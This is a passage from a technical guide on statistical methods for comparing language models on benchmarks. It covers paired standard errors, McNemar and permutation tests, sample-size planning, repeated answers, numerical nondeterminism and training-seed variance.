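SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

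Pairing removes only the difficulty that the models share. As Miller points out, the random parts of two separate answers are unrelated, so they contribute nothing to the covariance and the answer noise of both models stays in the difference. (Averaging several answers per question reduces it.)

Scores of 80% and 77% are compatible with very different amounts of evidence. In each row below, A leads by the same 15 questions out of 500:

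| Only A right | Only B right | Paired standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.00006 |
| 25 | 10 | 1.2 | 0.017 |
| 45 | 30 | 1.7 | 0.105 |
| 92 | 77 | 2.6 | 0.28 |

The bottom row is what one would expect if the models' successes were unrelated, and its standard error matches the unpaired one.

Questions that come in clusters need the correction described for single scores, applied to the differences. With d̄ for the average difference and d_ic for the difference on question *i* of cluster *c*:

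SE_paired, clustered = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² )

Difficulty that a passage poses equally to both models cancels in every d_ic, but some passages may still suit one model more than the other. Suppose the 500 questions belong to 100 passages, five to each, and the differences within a passage have an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The variance then grows by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 2.0 points, and z falls to 1.5.

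Such corrections can change conclusions on real leaderboards. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the nine pairs of adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For four pairs, the benchmark had too few questions for a paired test with 80% power. Treating each subject as a cluster raised the count to six. The higher count may be too pessimistic, since a new version of the benchmark would probably cover much the same subjects.

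### McNemar's test

For right-or-wrong marks there is a test that needs no standard error. McNemar's test, published in 1947, sets aside the 425 questions on which the models agree. If the models are equally good, each of the other 75 is as likely to favour A as B, so the number that favour A behaves like the number of heads in 75 tosses of a fair coin. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 45 to 30, in either direction:

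p = 2 × Σ_{k=45}^{75} C(75, k) / 2⁷⁵ = 0.105

where C(75, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 75. Statisticians also know this calculation as the sign test.

The large-sample version of the test replaces the coin tosses with a normal distribution:

z = (45 − 30) / √(45 + 30) = 1.73, which gives p = 0.083

This is almost the same as the paired *z*. They differ slightly because McNemar's test computes the variance assuming a true difference of zero, so it does not subtract the 0.0009.

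The exact p-value is larger because the number of heads must be a whole number. A result of exactly 45 has a probability of 2.1%, and the exact test counts all of it as "at least as uneven". A normal curve cut off at 45 counts only about half of it. The same happens in the other tail, so the two p-values differ by roughly 2.1 percentage points. The exact test therefore has a false-positive rate below its nominal level. With 75 disagreements, a split of 46 to 29 gives p = 0.064 and a split of 47 to 28 gives p = 0.037. No split gives a value in between, so a test at the 0.05 level has a false-positive rate of 3.7%.

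The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result in each tail, which gives 0.105 − 0.021 = 0.085 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false-positive rates of these tests in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs:

| Version, at the 0.05 level | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
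| Large-sample | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |

The averages are low partly because many scenarios had success rates close to 0% or 100%, where disagreements are rare. To detect a true difference of 25 points with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test 43. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against both the exact test and the large-sample test with a continuity correction, which approximates the exact test and is just as conservative.

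Software for evaluating language models often follows the older advice. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that uses the exact test below 25 disagreements and the continuity-corrected test above that. The choice of test hardly matters on a benchmark with hundreds of disagreements, but on a small benchmark it can determine whether the difference is significant. In that case, mid-p seems the better default unless someone needs a guarantee that the false positive rate never exceeds 5%.

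On a small benchmark, two models may disagree on too few questions for any result to be significant at the 0.05 level. If they disagree on five questions and A is right on all five, the exact p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Six out of six gives 0.031. Even so, paired tests can detect differences between models whose separate confidence intervals overlap. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) measured how often the verdicts of six models on the same 30 court cases flipped under an experimental swap. The models' intervals overlapped substantially, but exact McNemar tests found several pairs that differed at the 0.05 level. One of the paper's two main comparisons was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests.

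All the p-values so far are two-sided, so they count large leads for either model. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use a one-sided test because they are only checking whether a compressed model has become worse than the original. In the example, the one-sided exact p-value would be 0.053. A one-sided test is legitimate only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results, and in a comparison of alignment methods either method could turn out better.

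### Permutation tests, the paired bootstrap and graded scores

A permutation test extends the idea behind McNemar's test to any kind of score. If the methods made no difference, swapping the labels A and B on a question would change nothing important. The test goes as follows:

1. For each question, toss a coin and swap the two models' marks if it comes up heads.
2. Recompute the difference between the models.
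3. Repeat this many times, for example 10,000.
4. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

When answers are marked right or wrong, swapping the two models' marks on a question matters only if the models disagree, so the permutation test gives the exact McNemar p-value apart from simulation error. Chandrahas's library avoids simulation error for 12 questions or fewer by going through every combination of swaps. For F1 and similar scores, *Spark-LLM-Eval* recommends the permutation test and recomputes the score after each round of swaps. If the questions are clustered, the evaluator should swap the two models' results for each whole cluster together.

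A permutation test gives only a p-value, so an evaluator who also wants a confidence interval can use the paired bootstrap. It works like the percentile bootstrap for a single score, except that the evaluator takes both models' marks on each drawn question and records the difference between the averages. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) used this method with 2,000 resamples to compare two small language models on 2,000 questions. The two marks on each question must stay together, because drawing a separate set of questions for each model gives the unpaired standard error.

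Wang shows that the paired bootstrap, the sign test and the paired *z* test use nearly the same variance, so a disagreement between them on a large benchmark suggests a programming error. Pairing matters much more than which of the three tests is used. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint on the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference, but a paired bootstrap on the same answers gave *z* = 1.7. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised *z* to 3.5.

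Arawjo found that the methods give different results on small benchmarks, using simulations with 15 to 100 questions. For right-or-wrong marks, the paired percentile bootstrap interval contained the true difference only 63% of the time with 15 questions and 89% with 100. The simulations included extreme cases in which one model wins nearly every disagreement. When the models were truly equal, the bootstrap seldom indicated a difference, so its failures were in estimating the size of real differences.

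Arawjo recommends the Bonett-Price interval instead, whose average coverage was between 97% and 99%. It adds one invented disagreement in each direction and two questions to the total, then applies the paired formula. With *b* questions that only A gets right and *c* that only B gets right, set p₁ = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p₂ = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 √( (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / (n + 2) )

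For the 500 questions, this again gives an interval of −0.4 to 6.4 points. If two models have identical marks on 30 questions, the plain formula and the bootstrap both give an interval from 0 to 0, while Bonett-Price gives −8.7 to 8.7 points.

Graded scores, such as ratings or partial credit, are easier to handle. The paired *t* test uses the same ratio as the *z* test but replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier (2.05 for 30 questions) because the variance is estimated. In Arawjo's simulations with continuous scores, the *t* interval for the difference had about 95% coverage at every size from 15 questions up, while the *t* interval for a single model's score had only 88% coverage at 15 questions. The differences between similar models' scores are probably more symmetric than the scores themselves, so their average is closer to normally distributed.

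For p-values on graded scores, Arawjo prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the score differences by size and compares the ranks of A's wins with those of B's. It makes weaker assumptions about the shape of the data than the paired *t* test, but it does not test the average difference. Suppose A's answers earn one mark more than B's on 80 questions and four marks less on 20. The average difference is zero, yet the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.01 in A's favour. Papers on alignment methods nearly always claim a higher average, so the paired *t* test suits them better.

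| Type of score | Test | Interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, fewer than about 100 questions | McNemar, mid-p | Bonett-Price |
| Right or wrong, more questions | McNemar or paired *z* | Paired standard error |
| Partial credit or ratings | Paired *t*; Wilcoxon if ranks matter more than averages | Paired *t* |
| F1 and other scores that are not averages | Permutation | Paired bootstrap |
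| Any of these in clusters | Permutation by cluster, or clustered *z* for averages | Bootstrap by cluster, or clustered standard error for averages |

### Estimating the paired error from a published table

All of these tests need both models' scores on every question, but most papers report only averages. In a December 2025 study, since revised, Wang looked for a way to estimate the paired standard error without per-question scores. Wang computed this error for every pair of models, using leaderboards that publish each model's result on each question. The study draws on millions of answers across many benchmarks. Its results table covers 150 models on SWE-bench Verified and 150 on SWE-bench Pro, which makes 11,175 pairs on each.

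The paired variance turned out to be close to the variance of one model's score:

Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A) = p(1 − p), and so SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A)

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical standard error was 2.2 points for one model and 1.9 for a paired difference between two models. The unpaired formula would have given 3.1 for the difference. On SWE-bench Pro, the typical standard error was 1.6 points for one model and 1.5 for a paired difference, and the unpaired formula would have given 2.3. In the 500-question example, the rule gives 1.8 points, and the true paired error is 1.7.

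If both models have the same variance, the paired variance is 2 × Var(A) × (1 − correlation), so the rule amounts to assuming a correlation of 0.5. Wang offers a reason why real models come close to this. Suppose two similar models have the same chance *u* of solving a given question and answer independently. They disagree on it with probability 2u(1 − u). Most questions are either easy or hard for a given model, and a beta distribution with parameters *p* and 1 − *p*, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, describes the spread of *u* well. The average of 2u(1 − u) over that distribution is exactly p(1 − p).

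The explanation also predicts some of the exceptions. A model that guesses among four options has a 25% chance of answering each question correctly, so *u* does not vary and the average of 2u(1 − u) is 2p(1 − p), the unpaired variance. Wang found noise close to the unpaired level on multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU when models scored near chance. Two results on SWE-bench Verified were outliers because a system used a fixed filter where other systems draw a fresh answer. All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, and the measurements include no correction for clusters.

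A reader can quickly apply the rule to a table of scores. For a score of 80% on 500 independent questions, the standard error is 1.8 points, so a typical pair of models needs a gap of 1.96 × 1.8 = 3.5 points for significance. The published lead of 3.0 points is below that threshold, but the rule is inconclusive for leads this close to 3.5 because the threshold depends on the correlation. It would be 2.7 points at a correlation of 0.7 and 4.2 points at 0.3, the ends of Anthropic's range. Above about 5 points, the threshold for unrelated models, a lead is significant whenever the correlation is zero or more.

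Chandrahas's reanalysis of nine models' MMLU scores in the Llama 3 report shows how much assuming independence matters. Without scores on each of the 14,042 questions, Chandrahas treated the models as independent. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were then not significant after a correction for all 36 pairs. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. The unpaired *z* for that lead is 2.2, but Wang's rule gives a standard error of 0.25 points and a *z* of 3.1. The other two gaps, of 1.0 and 1.3 points, also exceed the rule's uncorrected thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. Chandrahas expected a paired analysis to find fewer doubtful gaps. Neither calculation accounts for differences in how the developers prompted or graded their models, and the table does not show whether there were any.

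### Models that are nearly identical

The rule is least reliable for models that differ very little. Kübler and colleagues studied models before and after compression, which stores some of their numbers less precisely. Such a pair typically disagrees on about 10% of questions when accuracy is around 50%. The paired variance is then about 0.10, while the rule gives 0.25 and the unpaired formula 0.50, so their standard errors are 1.6 and 2.2 times too large. In one case, compression lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 by 0.79 points across several benchmarks. Unpaired error bars obscured the drop, but the one-sided McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

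Two alignment methods applied to the same starting model may produce similar checkpoints. If each checkpoint gives almost the same answer every time it is asked a question, the two disagree only where training has made a difference, which keeps their paired error small. If they sample at a high temperature, even two copies of one checkpoint will often disagree, and Wang's explanation fully applies.

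The UAVBench paper treats some of its paired runs as independent, on the grounds that error bars that are too wide are conservative. They are conservative when a paper claims an improvement, because the claim has to pass a stricter test. They are not when a paper claims that safety training left mathematics scores intact, because a wide interval makes a real loss easier to dismiss as noise. Such a claim needs the paired interval and a statement of the largest loss that interval allows.

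## How many questions and repeated answers are needed

Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another and the two disagree on 15% of questions, as in the running example. A paired test on 500 questions will find a significant difference only 41% of the time. An evaluator can work this out beforehand and then use more questions, collect several answers to each one, or decide that the comparison isn't worth running.

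### The sample-size formula

For a paired comparison with one answer per question from each model, the required number of questions is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × Var(d) / δ²

- δ is the smallest true difference the evaluator wants to detect.
- Var(d) is the variance across questions of the paired difference d.
- α is the significance level. At 0.05, z_{α/2} is the familiar 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing a true difference of size δ. For 80% power it is 0.20, and z_β is 0.84.

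A difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference δ were exactly that large, the measured difference would fall below this threshold half the time. If δ is another 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% of measurements exceed the threshold. So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, or 2.8 × √(Var(d)/n), and solving for *n* gives the formula.

For right-or-wrong marks, Var(d) is the share of questions on which the models disagree, *q*, minus δ², which is usually small enough to ignore. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this simpler version:

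n ≈ 7.85 × q / δ², and minimum detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √(q / n)

With 15% disagreement, detecting 3 points takes 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.03² ≈ 1,300 questions. Since δ is squared, 2 points take about 2,900 and 1 point takes about 11,800. A benchmark of 500 questions has a minimum detectable difference of 4.9 points. (A measured lead of 3.4 points on it would already be significant, but a model that is truly 3.4 points better will reach that threshold only half the time.)

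The formula relies on a normal approximation. According to Fagerland and colleagues, the mid-p version of McNemar's test needs at most three more pairs than the large-sample version, so the formula suits both. The exact test needs noticeably more pairs. For clustered questions, the evaluator should multiply *n* by the design effect of the paired differences. A design effect of 1.4 raises the required number of questions from 1,300 to about 1,800.

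Some software calculates the number of questions for an unpaired test. For example, the closed-form calculation in Chandrahas's library treats the two models' scores as independent. For scores of 80% and 77%, such a formula gives about 2,900 questions, more than twice as many as the paired test needs. The library also offers a simulation that accounts for some questions being harder for both models.

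The disagreement rate is the hardest input to guess. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected public results for 1,707 combinations of a task and a compressed model, and compared each with the original model. The median disagreement was 12% overall, 14% on MMLU and 7.7% on GSM8K, but the middle half of the GSM8K results ranged from 4% to 20%. Two compression methods applied to the same model disagreed on 17.7% of 1,000 GSM8K questions, although their scores differed by only 0.6 points. The disagreement rate between two alignment methods applied to one starting model could plausibly fall anywhere in this range. An evaluator with no data can use Wang's rule and replace Var(d) with p(1 − p). At a score of 80%, this gives about 1,400 questions for a 3-point difference.

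### What common benchmarks can detect

The table gives minimum detectable differences in points, at the 0.05 level with 80% power and one answer per question. MATH is the full set of competition problems that MATH-500 is drawn from, and HumanEval is a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Benchmark | Questions | 5% disagreement | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 10.9 |
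| MATH-500, SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

When two models disagree on 15% of questions, only MATH and MMLU are large enough to reliably detect a 2-point improvement, and only MMLU is large enough to detect a 1-point improvement. The first HumanEval figure is barely attainable because two models that disagree on 5% of questions can differ by at most 5 points, so one of them would have to be right in virtually every disagreement.

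*PolyRoute* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with 322 test items in its main set, is one of the few benchmarks that report such figures. Its five best fine-tuned systems disagree on 3.6% of the items on average. At the stricter 0.01 level, the minimum detectable difference between them is 3.6 points, but the largest gap in the group is 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would need to differ by 34 points for the difference to be detectable. *PolyRoute* therefore does not rank systems by language.

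An evaluator who wants to claim that training did no harm also needs to calculate a sample size. The evaluator chooses a margin *m* in advance and shows that the difference lies within ±m. Singh does this with two one-sided tests. The required number of questions is about 6.2 × q / m². With 12% disagreement, a margin of 2 points requires 1,855 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. Both figures assume that the true difference is exactly zero, and any real difference increases them.

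### What small benchmarks do to a literature

Low power makes it easy to miss real improvements, and it also makes the significant results too large on average. On 500 questions with 15% disagreement, an observed lead has to reach 3.4 points to be significant. If the true lead is 3 points, the significant results average 4.6 points, because smaller observed leads are excluded.

The distortion is much worse for smaller true differences. If the true lead is half a point, the test is significant about 6% of the time. These significant results all overstate the size of the difference at least sixfold, and a fifth of them favour the wrong model. If researchers publish mainly significant results, readers see an exaggerated effect even when every test was done correctly.

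*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied this argument to research on language models. In one example, a new model is truly 2 points better than the old one, and the two agree on 90% of the items in a 500-item test set. The estimated power was about 25%, and significant results exaggerated the difference by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, power rose to nearly 80% and the exaggeration fell to a factor of 1.1.

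They then examined GLUE, at that time a popular collection of language-understanding tasks. The average improvement that papers claimed was below the minimum detectable difference on the three smallest test sets:

| Test set | Items | Minimum detectable difference | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

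Card and colleagues estimated that 46% of 57 improvements claimed in 14 papers came from comparisons with at least 80% power. This figure is rough because most of the papers did not report a significance test and individual answers were available for only ten models, so Card and colleagues had to predict disagreement rates from the models' scores. The models also date from before 2021, though the same power calculation applies to a 500-question benchmark today.

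Calculating power from the observed difference after a test adds no information because, as Card and colleagues point out, the result is only a transformation of the p-value.

### Repeated answers

Many benchmarks can't be enlarged, but models can answer the same questions again. If each model answers every question *K* times, averaging its marks on each question divides the answer variance by *K*. The question variance stays the same because the questions don't change.

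In Miller's example of a model whose chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the mean answer variance is 1/6. With *K* answers per question, the variance of the question averages is 1/12 + 1/(6K), compared with 1/4 for a single answer. The ratio of the two is

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) / (1/4) = (1 + 2/K) / 3

| Answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | No limit |
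|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance relative to one answer | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Standard error relative to one answer | 1 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The second answer removes a third of the variance, while going from six answers to ten removes only another 4% of the original variance. The ratio of answer variance to question variance, *r*, is 2 here. In general, questions and answers contribute equally to the variance when *K* = *r*, and further answers hardly help once *K* is several times *r*.

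In a paired comparison, *r* is usually larger. The full formula is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' mean answer variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. The question variance ω² measures how much A's true advantage over B changes from one question to another. Difficulty that the models share cancels out of ω², but their answer variances add up.

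Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks, based on an example without answer noise. In the example, two models have evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, and the aim is to detect a 3-point difference. Miller takes the paired variance ω² to be 1/9 and gets 969 questions, but his own formula gives a variance of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to 727. If each model instead gives a single right-or-wrong answer per question with the same chances of success, answer noise adds 1/6 per model to the variance, and the requirement rises to about 3,600 questions. Averaging ten answers per question lowers it to about 1,000.

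Wang measured both kinds of noise on real benchmarks and found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons, especially at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH-500, the standard error due to the questions was typically less than half that due to the answers, so *r* was above 4. Wang's explanation is that current models learn from similar data with similar methods, so the same questions tend to be hard for them.

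For the two training runs from one checkpoint that Wang tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio of the standard errors was about 1 to 6, so *r* was about 36. Averaging five answers should then multiply *z* by about 2.1, which matches the increase from 1.7 to 3.5 reported above. Comparing two alignment methods applied to the same starting model is a case of this kind, so repeated answers may be especially valuable there.

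Wang's figures for HumanEval, which apply to models that score around 50%, show the combined effect of pairing and averaging. The last column gives the standard errors multiplied by 2.8, for 80% power.

| Analysis | Lead needed for p < 0.05 | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, one answer | 8 | 11 |
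| Paired, averaged | 2 to 4 | 3 to 6 |

Repeated answers are unnecessary on multiple-choice questions that the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. The evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score, which eliminates the noise from sampling answers.

Averaging relies on one idea of what makes a model better. Wang gives the example of model A, which solves each problem on 10% of its tries, and model B, which always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B's average is 50% and A's is 10%. But if a program can check solutions and the model may try many times, A will eventually solve every problem and B only half. Alignment training can reduce the variety of a model's answers in this way, so a higher average may come with a lower success rate over many attempts.

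### Ten answers are not ten questions

If a model answers 500 questions ten times each, the evaluator gets 5,000 scores but no additional questions. If the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, with an average of 50%, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The correct value is 1.4. As with other clustered scores, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from the average score on each of the 500 questions.

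The same mistake can enter a sample-size calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of models editing R code, originally calculated the number of pairs of results needed, not the number of tasks. It then ran each task 13 times under each condition. The design effect of the paired differences ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so 13 repeats of a task gave as much information as about five independent tasks at best and one at worst.

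### Why temperature zero is no cure

Setting the temperature to zero changes what the benchmark measures, although it seems to remove answer noise without repeated answers. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, so it gets every question with a chance above 1/2 right and the others wrong, for a score of 75%. If people will use the model at temperature 1, 75% overstates the accuracy they will get.

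Lowering the temperature to zero may also just move the variance from the answers to the questions. If the chances of a correct answer at temperature 1 are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4 at temperature zero, because the model then gets each question either always right or always wrong. The total variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperatures, but at temperature 1 the evaluator can remove up to two thirds of it by averaging repeated answers. Miller therefore advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance. For two nearly identical checkpoints, temperature zero can still reduce the paired noise of a single run, but the result then applies only to temperature zero.

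The answers are also not fully repeatable. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type and number of graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts they process together. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is more probable, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

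Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured this effect by running four models at temperature zero under 12 configurations, which combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the score across configurations, in points, as a range over the four models. BF16 is a common 16-bit number format, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit one.

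| Benchmark | BF16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0 to 0.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy problems | 0.8 to 2.3 | 0 to 0.4 |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 1.7 to 9.2 | 0 |

In BF16, more than 90% of one model's MATH-500 answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32. If rounding affects two models independently, the BF16 figures for MATH-500 imply that the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.2 to 2.2 points, which is as large as many published improvements.

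FP32 takes twice the memory and time of BF16. To reduce this overhead, Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32. Fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged with this method. A method in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) makes outputs at different precisions more similar, though not necessarily identical, and adds less than 4% to running time in small batches. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers at a non-zero temperature and averaging the results when computing power allows. In their tests, averages of four sampled runs on MATH-500 varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points across six configurations in BF16.

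### Planning a comparison

A small pilot run provides the numbers for the formula:

1. Choose δ, the smallest difference that would affect a decision.
2. Draw about 100 questions at random, or whole clusters if the questions come in clusters. Have both models answer each question five times, with the settings of the final test.
3. For each model and question, compute the variance of the five marks, dividing by 4 and not by 5. The averages of these variances over the questions are σ_A² and σ_B².
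4. On each question, subtract B's average mark from A's. Take the variance of these differences across the questions and subtract (σ_A² + σ_B²)/5. The result is ω².
5. Put the three variances into the formula and try several values of *K*.

The subtraction in step 4 is necessary because an average of five answers still contains a fifth of the answer noise. When Wang left out this correction on MATH-500, the estimated question variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the question noise is too small for the pilot to measure.

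The pilot can use a development set. Card and colleagues found that, for models submitted to the reading benchmark SQuAD 2.0, the agreement rates between pairs of models on the development and test questions had a correlation of 0.99. For F1 and other scores that aren't averages, they recommend simulation. The evaluator generates many artificial datasets with the assumed difference, runs the planned test on each, and counts how often the result is significant in the right direction.

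Suppose the pilot gives σ_A² = σ_B² = 0.06 and ω² = 0.03. With one answer per question, the total is 0.15, as in the running example.

| Answers per question from each model | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum detectable difference on 500 questions | 4.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Questions needed to detect 3 points | 1,308 | 785 | 471 | 366 | 262 |

Five answers per question are enough to detect a 3-point difference on the 500-question benchmark. Detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power is impossible there, however many answers are collected per question, because the question noise alone is too large. A pilot of 100 questions estimates these variances only roughly, so planning for somewhat more noise than the pilot indicates is wise.

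When new questions are available, they are a better use of the budget than repeated answers because they reduce both kinds of noise. In this example, 1,308 questions with one answer each give the same precision as 471 questions with five, and take 1,308 answers per model instead of 2,355. An evaluator should therefore use all the questions before spending the rest of the budget on repeats. For people who write new benchmarks, a question may cost much more than an answer. If it costs *c* times as much as one answer from each model, the most economical number of answers per model to each question is √(r × c), which is ten when r = 4 and c = 25.

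*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes giving more repeats to the questions on which a model's answers vary most. After a first round on every question, a rule called Neyman allocation distributes the remaining answers in proportion to each question's estimated standard deviation. If difficulty is evenly spread and the standard deviations are known, this rule reduces the answer variance by only about 7% compared with equal repeats.

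This method can also bias the score. If the first round has two answers per question, a question that the model solves one time in ten will usually get two wrong answers. The question then gets no further tries and counts as zero. To avoid this, the evaluator can use the first round only for planning and compute the score from new answers, with at least one for every question.

If the claim is only about a fixed benchmark, a few repeats may be enough. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) used recorded results from five runs of each of the 880 programming tasks in LiveCodeBench. From these 4,400 runs, they drew one for every task and a second for 220 random tasks, 1,100 in all. They used the disagreements between the two runs of a task to bound the error from the runs they had not drawn. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the resulting 95% intervals were narrower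 on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The intervals are for the average of the 4,400 planned runs, so they leave out question noise and can't support a claim about skill.

The evaluator has to choose the number of questions and repeats before looking at the difference, whatever the design. Someone who keeps adding questions and testing again until p falls below 0.05 will eventually get a significant result even if the models are equally good.

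## Training seeds: testing a method and not one checkpoint

Suppose a team retrains both models from the running example with new seeds and changes nothing else. The new checkpoints might score 78% and 79%, which would reverse the order. Testing on more questions can't rule this out, because it only makes the scores of the two existing checkpoints more precise.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with the same reward and tested each run separately for an effect on the model's behavior. The effect was statistically significant in every run, but it was positive in two (0.046 and 0.110) and negative in the third (−0.070). Each test applied only to its own checkpoint, so none could establish what the reward does in general.

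### What a seed changes

Which random draws the seed controls depends on the training method.

Nearly every method shuffles its training examples. Each batch changes the weights that the next batch acts on, so a different order leads to different final weights. Many developers also use LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the pretrained weights and training small added matrices. Half of these matrices start from random values, whereas full fine-tuning usually has no random start. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which answers, or rollouts, the model samples during training. The model learns from these rollouts, so one lucky answer early on can affect the rest of training.

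*WinDOM* (2026) is unusually exact about what its training seed controlled. In its three GRPO runs, the seed determined which 8,000 training prompts were used, their order and the rollouts. All three runs started from byte-identical checkpoints.

Repeated runs capture variation only from the stages they repeat. *MLToolBench* (2026), a study of agents for machine learning tasks, started every reinforcement learning run from the same supervised checkpoint. The spread in its results therefore reflects variation from the reinforcement learning stage only. A claim about the whole pipeline would require repeating the supervised stage too.

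### The variance of a method's average

Suppose a team trains each method S times and gives all the checkpoints the same *n* questions. The average score of one method then has the variance

Var(method average) = τ²/S + κ²/n + σ²/(S × n)

- τ² is the training-seed variance.
- κ² is the question variance that all runs of the method share, because some questions are hard for every run.
- σ² is the remaining variance of a single mark. It includes answer noise and the luck of particular runs on particular questions.

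For the difference between two methods with similar τ² and σ², the variance is

Var(A − B) = 2τ²/S + ω²/n + 2σ²/(S × n)

where ω² measures how much A's advantage over B, averaged over many runs, changes from question to question. Only the number of runs reduces the first term.

The table gives the standard error of the difference, in points. It uses the variances from the pilot example (ω² = 0.03 and σ² = 0.06) and a training-seed standard deviation of 1.5 points, a middling value among published measurements.

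| Questions | 1 run per method | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| No limit | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

With one run per method, the standard error never falls below 2.1 points, however many questions the benchmark has. Using ten times as many questions lowers it from 2.7 to 2.2, while using five runs per method on the original 500 questions lowers it to 1.4. The paired standard error of 1.7 points for the two original checkpoints was correct for those checkpoints, but too small for a claim about the methods.

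Testing the same checkpoints again doesn't help much either. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) calculated how many seeds it would take to detect a 5-point gap between two kinds of small reinforcement learning agents. Evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once lowered the number only from 43 to 36.

### The Welch test

The simplest analysis reduces each run to its benchmark score and compares the two lists of scores. The Welch test is a *t* test that allows the two methods to have different spreads. With Ā and B̄ for the methods' average scores and s_A and s_B for the standard deviations between their runs, it computes

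t = (Ā − B̄) / √(s_A²/S + s_B²/S)

The degrees of freedom, which determine the multiplier from the *t* distribution, are

ν = (S − 1) × (s_A² + s_B²)² / (s_A⁴ + s_B⁴)

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, propose a preference method called GAPO and compare it with SimPO on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model decides how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model. In their main table, which has one score per method, GAPO leads on Mistral-7B by 35.7% to 32.1%. They then trained both methods with three more seeds, which gave 34.5 ± 0.7 for GAPO and 31.4 ± 1.4 for SimPO.

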